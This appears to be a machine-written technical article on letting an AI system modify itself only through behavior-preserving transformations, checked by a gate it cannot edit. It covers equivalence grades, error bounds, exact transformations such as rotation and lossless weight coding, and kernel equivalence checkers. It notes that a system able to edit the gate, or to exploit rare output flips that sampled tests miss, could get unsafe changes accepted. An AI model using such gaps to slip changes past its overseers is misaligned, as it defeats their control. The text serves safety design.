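# Behavior-Preserving Model Transformations as a Safe Class of AI Self-Modification

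## What counts as the same behavior

A behavior-preserving transformation changes how an AI model computes its answers but keeps the answers the same or nearly the same. Companies that serve large models routinely apply such transformations because smaller or faster models cost less to run. The idea is older than AI. A compiler translates a program people can read into one a processor can execute, and programmers rely on the translated program to do what the original did.

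A self-modifying AI system could be allowed to make itself faster or cheaper to run, but not to change its behavior. How much this rule would restrict the system depends on what counts as the same behavior, which could mean anything from identical output bits on every input to equal scores on a test.

### From weights to replies

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. The function works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits of 4.1 and 3.9, their probabilities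 would be 55% and 45%.

Decoding is the step that picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding all but the 20 or so most likely. Either way, each chosen token becomes part of the input for every later token.

Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate results, in fewer bits. Pruning deletes weights or whole components that seem to contribute little. Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Compilation leaves the weights unchanged and rewrites the program that runs the model, for example by merging several kernels (small programs that each run one of the model's operations on a graphics processor). In each case, the original is the approved model, and the candidate is the transformed version that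 would replace it.

### The equivalence permission

An equivalence permission is a rule that lets a system replace itself with a modified version, the candidate, only when the candidate's outputs match the original's under a stated definition of "match". The system may have made the candidate by rewriting a kernel, quantizing its own weights or training a smaller copy of itself, and the rule is the same in each case. A gate, the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change, compares the two models. The system must not be able to modify the gate, since a system that could edit the definition of a match could get any change accepted. The candidate takes over only if the gate finds a match, so the original stays in place after a mismatch or when the gate reaches no verdict.

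The gate's specification must define "output", which can mean the logits, the probabilities, the chosen token or the complete reply, because two models can match on one of these and differ on another. It must also define the decoding settings and the set of prompts. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10<sup>51</sup> possible ten-token prompts, so a gate that runs both models side by side can test only a sample of them, and a claim about all prompts needs a proof. A gate is sound if it never accepts a change that violates the property it checks, but a sound gate may still check the wrong property.

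An approval usually rests on safety-relevant behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, being honest or respecting limits on actions. Preserving all outputs is a different requirement from preserving that behavior, but it is sufficient, which is why verified compilers are valuable. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a compiler for a large part of the C programming language with a machine-checked proof that compiled programs keep the meaning of their source. Any safety property proved of the source code therefore also holds for the compiled code.

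Approval doesn't require identical outputs. A candidate could word every answer differently and still refuse exactly the requests that the original refuses. Du, Khan and colleagues (*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, 2026) ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same programming problems in two 16-bit number formats. Only 26.2% of the replies matched token for token, but the resulting programs both passed or both failed on 97.6% of the problems.

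A candidate that fully preserves the original's behavior also preserves its faults. If the original gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks in verse, so does the candidate. Even a small difference in outputs can seriously affect safety. A candidate that differs from the original on one prompt in a million will pass almost any comparison based on sampling, and those rare prompts may be the ones that mattered for the approval.

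### Grades of sameness

| Grade | Condition | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise equality | Both models return exactly the same bits for every input | Speed, memory use, internal structure |
| Exact-arithmetic equivalence | Both compute the same mathematical function over the real numbers | Computed values, through rounding |
| Distributional equality | Both produce every possible reply with the same probability | The logits |
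| ε-equivalence | No output value differs by more than a fixed bound ε on a stated set of inputs | The top choice, where its lead is small |
| Top-1 equivalence | Both rank the same output first on a stated set of inputs | The probabilities |
| Preservation of one named property | Both behave alike in one respect, such as which requests they refuse | Everything else |
| Equal test scores | Both reach the same average on a test | The answer to any particular question |

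The grades run roughly from strongest to weakest, but they do not form a perfect chain of implication. Under the same decoding settings, bitwise equality of the logits implies distributional equality, ε-equivalence for every ε, top-1 equivalence and preservation of every property of the outputs. It does not strictly imply exact-arithmetic equivalence, because two functions can differ mathematically by a term that rounding always removes from the computed values. Exact-arithmetic equivalence implies the lower grades only for idealized models that do not round.

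Bitwise equality is easy to get for a single operation. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a graphics processor multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times and returned the same bits every time. However, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, found that some kernels give repeatable results when a query runs alone, but not when the server processes it together with other users' requests. Two runs of the same unmodified model on the same query can therefore differ bitwise.

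Distributional equality makes the next-token probabilities identical, so it implies their ε-equivalence. It doesn't imply ε-equivalence of the raw logits, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Under plain sampling, it also implies top-1 equivalence, except when tokens tie for the highest probability.

Without further conditions, neither ε-equivalence nor top-1 equivalence implies the other. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two networks that sort inputs into three classes. For some input, one returns the values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the other returns 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15. Both rank the classes in the same order, with the second class first, but their values for that class differ by 0.1, so the pair fails ε-equivalence at ε = 0.05. If each change in a series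 preserves top-1 equivalence, the whole series does too, whereas two changes that each stay within ε can together exceed it. This difference matters when a system makes many changes in a row.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends ε-equivalence for networks that predict quantities and top-1 equivalence for networks that classify. A language model can fit either description, depending on how its tokens are chosen. Greedy decoding uses it as a classifier over tokens, so two models give identical replies if they are top-1 equivalent on the prompt and every partial reply. Sampling uses the probabilities themselves, so top-1 equivalence guarantees little. For example, a candidate model could still rank a refusal first even though the probability of refusing had fallen from 99% to 51%.

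Equal test scores are by far the weakest grade of sameness. A flip is a prompt on which the original and the candidate receive different labels, and a shift is the net difference in a rate between them. When Du and colleagues gave 100 mathematics problems to the Qwen model in the two number formats, it solved 27% in one and 28% in the other. It solved nine problems only in the first format and ten only in the second, so there were 19 flips but a shift of only one percentage point. The flip rate varies a good deal between models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 66% of the problems, and only 2% flipped.

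### The margin rule

ε-equivalence of the logits does protect the top choice when that choice leads by enough. Suppose no logit moves by more than ε. At worst the leader falls by ε and a rival rises by ε, which closes the gap by 2ε. A lead of more than 2ε therefore survives.

If two tokens have logits of 4.1 and 3.9, the first leads by 0.2. When each logit can change by at most ε = 0.05, the gap can shrink by at most 0.1, to 4.05 against 3.95, and greedy decoding still picks the same token. When ε = 0.15, the gap can shrink by as much as 0.3, so the first logit may fall to 3.95 while the second rises to 4.05, and greedy decoding then picks the other token. But if both logits rise by 0.15, the gap stays at 0.2 and the choice doesn't change. Du and colleagues state that the top choice changes if and only if some other token's logit gains on the top token's by more than the original gap between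 them.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to compressed models, using it to carry a guarantee from a pruned classifier back to its original. Suppose each output of the pruned network stays within τ of the original's throughout a region of inputs. If the correct class leads by more than 2τ everywhere in that region in the pruned network, the original also classifies the whole region correctly. If the correct class instead trails another class by 2τ or more anywhere in the region, the original provably fails somewhere in it. Between these thresholds, the rule is inconclusive. The argument is symmetric, so a gate can also use it to carry a guarantee from an original model to a candidate.

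The rule is hard to satisfy in language models because some leads are tiny. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama-1.1B with greedy decoding on 100 mathematics prompts in both number formats, and 59 of the replies diverged. The top two logits were exactly tied at the first differing token in 30 of those 59 cases, so the median lead there was zero. For prompts whose replies agreed, the median lead was about 5.9. When two logits are tied, the rule can't guarantee the same token for any positive ε. One changed token can also change everything after it, and 24 of the 59 diverging pairs ended with different lengths, in one case by 236 tokens.

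The rule is also conservative. The largest change among tens of thousands of logits usually falls on a token that had no realistic chance of being chosen, so a gate that applies the rule literally will reject many harmless candidate transformations.

### How small differences add up over a reply

With sampling, there is no single top choice to protect, so the natural measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. An event can be any yes-or-no fact about a reply, such as whether it complies with a harmful request. As Price and colleagues point out, a small distance between the distributions over whole replies therefore limits the change in every test of this kind. At a distance of 0.02, the chance of a refusal on a given prompt can change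 by at most two percentage points.

Suppose that after any given text the two models' next-token distributions differ by at most δ in total variation. Their n-token replies then differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)<sup>n</sup>.

*On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) proves a more general form of this bound with a technique called coupling. Here, coupling means drawing the two replies jointly so that both models pick the same token as often as their probabilities allow. As long as the two texts are still identical, the next tokens agree with probability at least 1 − δ, so the replies stay identical through n tokens with probability at least (1 − δ)<sup>n</sup>. A test can tell them apart only in the remaining cases.

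Even with a per-token difference of δ = 0.001, the bound is about 10% at 100 tokens, 39% at 500 and 86% at 2,000. Adding up the per-token differences gives a looser bound, nδ, which equals 2 at 2,000 tokens and so excludes nothing. To keep the bound to 1% over 2,000 tokens, a gate would need a δ threshold of about 0.000005.

The 86% is an upper limit that can be reached. If at every step the candidate had a 0.1% chance of emitting some token that the original never emits, 86% of its 2,000-token replies would contain such a token. Ordinary differences may add up to much less. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) proves that the distance between whole replies is at most the expected sum of the per-token distances along replies drawn from one of the models. If the per-token distance averages 0.00001, the distance between 2,000-token replies is at most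 2%, even if a few tokens reach 0.001. The bound also depends on the property being tested. For a test that uses only the first 20 tokens to check whether a reply opens with a refusal, the bound is 2% at δ = 0.001. There is no such reduction for a limit on actions that has to hold throughout a long task.

A bound on the logits also limits δ. If no logit moves by more than ε, the log-odds of any set of tokens (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of all other tokens) move by at most 2ε. A probability changes at most a quarter as fast as its log-odds, so δ is at most ε/2 under plain sampling. The tolerance of 0.05 that preserved a lead of 0.2 under greedy decoding therefore allows a δ of up to 0.025, and the bound for sampled replies passes 99% before the 200th token.

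Measured distances can be large even when the weights are identical. Price and colleagues compared two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, running the same Qwen3-0.6B weights. On their reference prompt, the total variation distance grew with reply length and reached 0.586 at 500 tokens. About half of that came from replies containing a token that one program had excluded because it fell outside the 20 most likely. When the researchers rescored the same replies using other batch sizes, the distance fell to 0.363 and 0.423. A gate that required equal distributions would reject a switch between these two programs, which most operators would consider routine. A gate that allows some distance has to specify the reply length, sampling cut-off and serving conditions as well as the maximum distance.

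## Changes that are exact by construction

Some transformations come with a proof that the candidate matches the original on every input, so instead of comparing outputs, the gate only has to check that the system applied the transformation correctly. Most of these proofs are a few lines of algebra about real numbers, so they don't account for rounding.

An AI permitted to make only these transformations could still save useful amounts of memory and time. Lossless coding shrinks a 16-bit model by about 30%, and speculative sampling can make text generation two to three times as fast. The other transformations save little or nothing in a large language model.

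| Transformation | Grade on paper | Grade after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering hidden neurons | Exact-arithmetic equivalence | ε-equivalence |
| Rescaling across a ReLU | Exact-arithmetic equivalence | Bitwise equality if the factor is a power of two, otherwise ε-equivalence |
| Removing stable neurons | Exact-arithmetic equivalence on a stated set of inputs | ε-equivalence on that set |
| Rotating internal coordinates | Exact-arithmetic equivalence | ε-equivalence |
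| Adding neurons, attention heads or layers | Exact-arithmetic equivalence | ε-equivalence |
| Lossless coding of weights | Bitwise equality | Bitwise equality if the same kernels run on the restored weights |
| Speculative sampling | Distributional equality | ε-equivalence of the next-token probabilities |

None of the proofs supplies a value for ε, which depends on the number format and the kernels.

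### Reordering and rescaling neurons

A neuron in a hidden layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function σ. The next layer multiplies the neuron's output by an outgoing weight and adds it to the contributions of the other neurons. If neuron j has incoming weights w<sub>j</sub>, bias b<sub>j</sub> and outgoing weight a<sub>j</sub>, a layer of n neurons contributes

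a<sub>1</sub>σ(w<sub>1</sub>·x + b<sub>1</sub>) + … + a<sub>n</sub>σ(w<sub>n</sub>·x + b<sub>n</sub>).

Moving a neuron to another position, together with all its weights, only reorders the terms of this sum, so the total stays the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives a formal version of this proof.

Most current language models are transformers, which alternate attention blocks with feed-forward blocks. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks contain hidden neurons of this kind. The neurons in each feed-forward block can be reordered independently of the other blocks, according to *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025). In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which Nikulin uses as a test case in *Unweight* (2026), each feed-forward block has 14,336 hidden neurons, so a single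 block has more than 10<sup>53,000</sup> orderings that compute the same function. The computed values can differ in their last bits, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

Rescaling works for neurons whose activation function is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weight by α therefore changes nothing:

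(a/α)·ReLU(α(w·x + b)) = a·ReLU(w·x + b).

If α is a power of two, the multiplication changes only the exponents of the stored numbers, so even the output bits stay the same unless a number leaves the range of the format. With any other factor, the new weights usually need rounding.

Llama 3.1's feed-forward blocks use a smooth function called SiLU instead of the ReLU. They compute two values for each hidden neuron, pass one through SiLU and multiply the result by the other. SiLU doesn't scale the way the ReLU does, but the other value is a linear function of the input, so doubling the weights that produce it and halving the neuron's outgoing weights is also exact.

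Reordering and rescaling do not save memory or time, but they show that two models can have very different weights and still compute the same function. A gate that compared weights would therefore reject many harmless candidates. Rescaling can also change how a model responds to later training.

### Removing stable neurons

Some neurons can be deleted without changing the network's output. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021) call a ReLU neuron stable if it is always off or always linear on valid inputs. A neuron that is always off can be deleted because its total before the ReLU is never positive, so it always outputs 0.

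If the sum of a neuron's weighted inputs and bias is never negative, the ReLU has no effect and the neuron simply outputs that sum. Such a neuron is redundant if its incoming weights are a linear combination of those of other such neurons in the same layer. For example, suppose all biases are zero and neuron 3's incoming weights are the sum of those of neurons 1 and 2. Neuron 3's output is then always the sum of their outputs, so it can be deleted if its outgoing weights are added to theirs. Nonzero biases only add a constant, which the next layer's biases can absorb.

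Whether a neuron can be proved stable, meaning always on or always off, depends on which inputs count as valid. If inputs can be any real numbers, a first-layer neuron with any nonzero incoming weight is on for some inputs and off for others. Serra and colleagues worked with small image classifiers, where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. They first ran the training images through the network and ruled out neurons that were on for some images and off for others. They then used an optimization solver to search for a valid input that would put one of the remaining neurons into a state not yet seen for that neuron. Once the solver proves that no such input exists, the neurons that have not been ruled out are stable.

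This removed around 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from classifiers of handwritten digits, and up to 56% of the connections from classifiers of small color photographs. All these networks were trained with a penalty on large weights, at a strength that didn't reduce accuracy. Without the penalty, almost nothing could be removed. Ordinary pruning, which deletes the smallest weights first, would have missed some of these connections, because their weights were so large that it would have reached them only after deleting about 99% of all connections.

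The researchers also tried skipping the solver and relying on the training images alone. Around 1% of the neurons that looked stable on those images were not stable on the test images, so a gate that used this shortcut would have no proof of equivalence.

The largest networks in the study had two layers of 800 neurons or five layers of 100, and the solver is too slow for very large networks. The method also wouldn't find any stable neurons in a model like Llama 3.1, because its activation function, SiLU, isn't exactly zero or exactly linear over any range of inputs.

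### Rotating a transformer's internal coordinates

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of blocks. Each block normalizes the vector, multiplies it by an input matrix W<sub>in</sub>, applies a nonlinear operation, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W<sub>out</sub>. It then adds this output to the vector that entered the block. After the last block, a final matrix W<sub>head</sub> turns the vector into logits.

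Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that all these vectors can be rotated without changing the output. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Its transpose Q<sup>T</sup> undoes it. The new model multiplies the table of starting vectors and every W<sub>out</sub> by Q on the right, and every W<sub>in</sub> and W<sub>head</sub> by Q<sup>T</sup> on the left. The proof follows one vector x through the model:

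1. The new model starts with xQ where the original starts with x.
2. RMSNorm, a common normalization step, divides a vector by a multiple of its length. Since xQ is as long as x, the result is the original's normalized vector times Q.
3. Multiplying by Q<sup>T</sup>W<sub>in</sub> cancels the rotation, so the nonlinear operation receives exactly the same numbers as before.
4. Multiplying by W<sub>out</sub>Q rotates the block's result, which the model then adds to xQ. The sum is the original's sum times Q, and the next block repeats the same steps.
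5. At the end, Q<sup>T</sup>W<sub>head</sub> cancels the last rotation and gives the original logits.

For example, a quarter turn takes the vector (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have length 5. Some models instead use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. That average is 3.5 before the turn and −0.5 after it, so the proof fails at the second step. Ashkboos and colleagues get around this by moving the subtraction into the preceding output matrix and the learned scales into the next input matrix, which leaves plain RMSNorm between the blocks.

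*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists several more symmetries of this kind in attention. For instance, adding the same vector to every token's key (the vector that attention compares with the current token's query) adds the same number to all of the current token's attention scores, and the softmax cancels that number.

Rotation alone doesn't reduce a model's size or compute, but it can prepare the model for compression. SliceGPT rotates a model to concentrate most of the signal in a few coordinates, then deletes the others. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a model to remove unusually large values, which are hard to store in few bits, then quantizes it to 4 bits. In both methods the savings come from the compression step, which changes the model's function, so a strict gate would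 reject the compressed model even though it would accept the rotated one.

### Growing a model without changing its function

A model can also become larger without changing its outputs. Net2Net, an early method, widens a layer by copying a neuron and giving each copy half of the original outgoing weight. This preserves the output because a·σ(z) = (a/2)·σ(z) + (a/2)·σ(z). To add a layer to a ReLU network, Net2Net inserts one that initially passes its input through unchanged.

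Copying can change a transformer's function. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) proves that most earlier growth methods don't strictly preserve the function of a network with LayerNorm. For example, copying the first entry of the vector (1, 3) gives (1, 1, 3) and lowers the average from 2 to about 1.67, so the normalized values change.

*Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) sets some of the new weights to zero instead of copying existing ones. It describes six expansions, which can be combined: more hidden neurons, more attention heads, larger outputs from each head, larger queries and keys, longer token vectors and more layers. A new hidden neuron starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it contributes nothing to the next layer. A new layer starts with zeros in its output matrices, so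 it adds nothing to the token vectors.

Two of the expansions also need a correction factor. Attention divides the product of a query and a key by the square root of their length k. Extending the keys with zeros leaves the product unchanged but increases the divisor, so Gesmundo and Maile multiply the keys by √(k<sub>new</sub>/k<sub>old</sub>). Extending them from 64 to 256 entries gives a factor of exactly 2, which causes no rounding, but extending them from 64 to 128 gives √2, which does. Longer token vectors need a similar correction because RMSNorm averages over the number of entries.

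The larger model takes more compute to run and at first does nothing new, so growth only makes sense as preparation for training. The proof for hidden neurons holds for any incoming weights, as long as the outgoing weights are zero. Later training can change those zeros so that the new neurons affect the output. An equivalence permission would allow the expansion, and would block the later training only if the gate also compared the trained model with the original.

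### Storing the same weights in fewer bits

Most language models store each weight in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, and seven for the digits. The exponent sets the rough size of the number and is very predictable. In *ZipNN*, Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in typical models, and that the 12 most common cover almost 99.9% of the weights.

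Huffman coding takes advantage of this by giving common values shorter codes. Suppose four exponents occur with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Fixed-length codes would need two bits each, while the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 need 1.75 bits on average. No code is the beginning of another, so a decoder can read a string of them in only one way and recovers every exponent exactly. In real models, the exponents contain about 2.6 bits of information, so a weight needs roughly 10.6 bits instead of 16.

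ZipNN shrinks BF16 models by about 33% and 32-bit models by about 17%, but only for storage and downloads. DFloat11, which Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) present in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, keeps the weights compressed in GPU memory and restores each block just before use. It shrinks Llama 3.1 405B from 812 to 551 gigabytes, so the model fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs instead of two. Zhang and colleagues compared the restored weight matrices of 15 models with the originals and found every bit identical.

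The effect on speed depends on the hardware and on what the compressed model is compared with. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that DFloat11 generates tokens 2.3 to 46.2 times as fast as an uncompressed model that is too large for the graphics processor and must keep some of its weights in ordinary memory. When the uncompressed model fits, decompression can take more time than it saves. *ZipServ* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this delay with fixed-length codes and a kernel that decompresses weights inside the matrix multiplication. On two types of graphics processor with limited memory bandwidth, its models were about 28% smaller and generated tokens 1.22 times as fast on average as under the standard serving program vLLM.

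On the faster processors common in data centers, results are mixed. Nikulin's system at Cloudflare made Llama 3.1 8B 13% smaller on an Nvidia H100 but reduced its speed by 30–41%. A version meant only for distribution was 22% smaller. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the freed memory to serve more requests at once. For Mixtral-176B, the maximum rose from 20 to 95 requests, and throughput increased by a factor of up to 1.6.

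Quantization from 16 to 4 bits would save about 75% of the memory, so allowing only exact changes means giving up much of that saving. Quantized weights can still be compressed somewhat without loss. Tan and colleagues estimate that weights quantized with the common methods AWQ and SmoothQuant take up 1.1 to 1.3 times the theoretical minimum.

Identical weights guarantee identical outputs only if the same kernels run on them. DFloat11 passes its restored weights to an ordinary matrix multiplication kernel, but ZipServ uses its own, which may add the products in a different order. A gate that requires bitwise equality would therefore have to check the kernel as well as the weights.

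### Drafting tokens with a smaller model

A large model generates text slowly mainly because it must read all its weights from memory for every new token, so scoring several tokens at once takes hardly any longer than scoring one. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced speculative sampling, which takes advantage of this. A small, fast model drafts a few tokens, and the large model scores all of them in a single run. An acceptance rule then determines which drafted tokens to keep.

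Let p and q be the large and small models' respective distributions for the next token. The rule accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the excess of p over q, max(0, p − q), scaled to sum to 1.

Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, with p = (0.7, 0.3) and q = (0.5, 0.5). The small model drafts A half the time, and the rule always accepts it because 0.7/0.5 is more than 1. This contributes 0.5 to A's probability. The small model drafts B the other half of the time, and the rule accepts it with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which contributes 0.3 to B's probability. In the remaining 20% of cases, the rule rejects B. The excess of p over q is 0.2 for A and 0 for B, so the replacement is always A. A therefore has probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and B has 0.3, exactly as in p.

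The general proof has the same structure. A token x comes from an accepted draft with probability q(x)·min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The rule rejects the draft with probability 1 − Σ min(p, q). This is also the total excess of p over q, so scaling the excess and multiplying by the chance of a rejection cancel out. Replacements therefore add max(0, p(x) − q(x)), and

min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

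The proof holds for any q. A poor draft model makes generation slower but can't change the distribution of replies, as long as the rule uses the probabilities the draft was actually sampled from. A system could therefore replace its draft model any number of times, and the gate would only need to check the code that applies the rule.

The chance of acceptance is one minus the total variation distance between p and q, or 0.8 in the example. At that rate, the large model produces an average of 3.69 tokens per run if five tokens are drafted each round. It also does 63% more arithmetic per token produced, so the method helps only when the processor has capacity to spare. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speedup of two to three times on the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, measured 2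 to 2.5 times on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives two to three times.

Speculative sampling preserves the distribution of replies, but not the reply that a given random seed would produce. Chen and colleagues add that it preserves the distribution "within hardware numerics", because scoring several tokens together can round differently from scoring them one at a time. These rounding differences can affect even greedy decoding, where the replies should be identical. In the tests in *Lossless but Not Free* (2026), the number of tokens scored together did not affect the logits when the model ran in 32-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but it did when a quantized version ran on Apple's graphics software.

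The same study compared about 9,200 tokens from speculative sampling with about as many from ordinary sampling and found no detectable difference. A test with artificial models used about 21,000 tokens per method and gave a p-value of 0.029. That passed the study's threshold of 0.01 but would have failed the more usual 0.05. Samples of this size can reveal a serious programming error but not a rare difference, so the main evidence for equivalence is the proof.

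Some methods called speculative decoding don't have this guarantee. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) covers relaxed versions, which accept more drafted tokens by replacing p with a different target distribution. Their output follows that distribution instead of the original model's, so a strict gate would have to reject these methods.

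## Rewritten code and compilers: exact proofs and rounding error

An AI system can make itself faster by rewriting its kernels without changing its weights. Speculative sampling and rotated coordinates each have a single proof that covers every use of the method, but each rewritten kernel needs its own proof because programmers, compilers and AI systems reorganize the computation in different ways. Several checkers can now find these proofs automatically from just the old and new code, often within minutes. A gate that uses such a checker can accept kernels from untrusted sources.

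These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but processors round numbers. So two kernels that provably compute the same function usually return slightly different logits, which sometimes lead to different replies.

### One expression for every output

A kernel reads arrays of numbers (tensors) and writes new ones. A checker can compare an optimized kernel with a trusted reference by running both on symbols instead of numbers. Where a processor would add 2 and 3 and store 5, the checker adds x and y and stores the expression x + y. Each output is then an algebraic expression in the inputs. For each output, the checker subtracts one kernel's expression from the other's. If the difference is zero, the two kernels agree on that output for every input.

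Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, present Volta, the first checker of this kind for graphics processors. Their main example is the softmax, which attention applies to its scores. For four scores, the naive kernel computes

y<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>x<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>x<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>x<sub>2</sub></sup> + e<sup>x<sub>3</sub></sup> + e<sup>x<sub>4</sub></sup>).

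FlashAttention, a widely used fast attention kernel, computes the softmax "online". It reads the scores one at a time and keeps only the largest score so far, m, and a running total, d. When a new score v arrives, the new maximum is m′ = max(m, v) and the new total is

d′ = d·e<sup>m − m′</sup> + e<sup>v − m′</sup>.

After the last score, output i is e<sup>x<sub>i</sub> − m</sup>/d. Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from growing too large for the number format.

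Suppose the exponentials of the four scores are 1, 2, 4 and 3. The naive kernel divides each by their sum, 10, and returns 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. In the online kernel, the total starts at 1 and becomes 1 × ½ + 1 = 1.5 after the second score and 1.5 × ½ + 1 = 1.75 after the third. The fourth score doesn't raise the maximum, so it adds ¾, for a total of 2.5. The first output is ¼ ÷ 2.5 = 0.1, the same as in the naive kernel, and the other three also match.

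Volta shows that this works for any four scores. If M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub> and M<sub>3</sub> are the maxima after the second, third and fourth scores, the symbolic run gives the total

D = ((e<sup>x<sub>1</sub> − M<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>x<sub>2</sub> − M<sub>1</sub></sup>)·e<sup>M<sub>1</sub> − M<sub>2</sub></sup> + e<sup>x<sub>3</sub> − M<sub>2</sub></sup>)·e<sup>M<sub>2</sub> − M<sub>3</sub></sup> + e<sup>x<sub>4</sub> − M<sub>3</sub></sup>.

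Multiplying this out cancels M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> and leaves the naive kernel's sum times e<sup>−M<sub>3</sub></sup>. The same factor appears in the numerator of every output, so it cancels too.

Such cancellations are hard to find automatically, and Z3, a general-purpose solver, failed on the FlashAttention kernels. Volta instead rewrites each difference as a sum of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, in which no two exponents differ only by a constant. Driscoll and colleagues prove that such a sum is zero for all inputs only if every polynomial in it is zero, so Volta only has to compare coefficients. They divide the sum by its fastest-growing exponential. As the input grows, all the other terms approach zero, so the polynomial that remains must too, and only the zero polynomial does that. Repeating the argument shows that the other polynomials are also zero. The theorem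 doesn't cover the max function or exponentials inside exponents, but Volta's simplification rules are sufficient for the softmax.

A kernel also runs on many threads at once, and the threads exchange intermediate results through shared memory. If one thread can read a value before another has written it, the result depends on timing, a problem called a data race. Volta can't try every order of events, so it runs the threads in one fixed order and records each memory access. If it finds no race, a theorem guarantees that every other order gives the same expressions. Driscoll and colleagues verified the central step of that theorem with the proof assistant Agda. Volta rejected three of the seven kernels in a widely cited Nvidia tutorial because they had races, which arose from relying on a form of synchronization that Nvidia no longer guarantees.

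Volta proved in less than three minutes that FlashAttention kernels compute the same function as a simple single-threaded reference. It also verified three matrix multiplication kernels that the coding agent Claude Code wrote, and a convolution kernel that language models had optimized over 13 rounds to run 1.8 times as fast as the standard PyTorch version.

### What Volta assumes

Volta can check a kernel only if the number of threads and the size of every tensor are known in advance, and no memory address or branch depends on the input values. Matrix multiplication meets these conditions because it follows the same steps for any input. The steps in sorting depend on the values being sorted, so Volta can't check the kernels that choose which parts of a mixture-of-experts model process a token. It also can't check the RMSNorm step of a transformer, because it doesn't support square roots.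 When a kernel violates these conditions, Volta stops with an error.

A graphics processor divides a kernel's work among blocks of threads, and each block usually computes its own part of the output. Volta compares only the first block of each kernel and assumes, without checking, that the others behave the same way. That is reasonable for ordinary kernels, but code can look up its own block number and behave differently in later blocks. If the code's author isn't trusted, a gate would have to compare every block, which Driscoll and colleagues warn could take too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

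Volta also compares the programs in PTX, the lowest-level code that Nvidia documents for its processors. Its proof assumes that Nvidia's software correctly translates PTX into the instructions that actually run.

### What differential testing misses

Developers usually check a new kernel by differential testing. They run it and a reference on the same random tensors and accept it if all the outputs agree within a tolerance. In *RACER*, Vu and Tan (2026) used their symbolic checker, Racer, to look for bugs that this procedure had missed. Racer covers more kinds of kernel than Volta and compares all thread blocks. They ran it on 2,408 production kernels from 41 open-source projects and found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. So far, 41 of the new bugs are confirmed. The projects have fixed 29 and acknowledged four, and outside contributors have validated the other eight.

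One of the known bugs was in a kernel that vLLM had shipped for the language model GPT-J. The kernel paired the wrong entries of each token's vector. For one output, Racer obtained c·x<sub>0</sub> − s·x<sub>2</sub> from this kernel and c·x<sub>0</sub> − s·x<sub>1</sub> from the reference. The difference is s(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>), so running both on the counterexample s = 1, x<sub>1</sub> = 1 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0 gives outputs that differ by 1.

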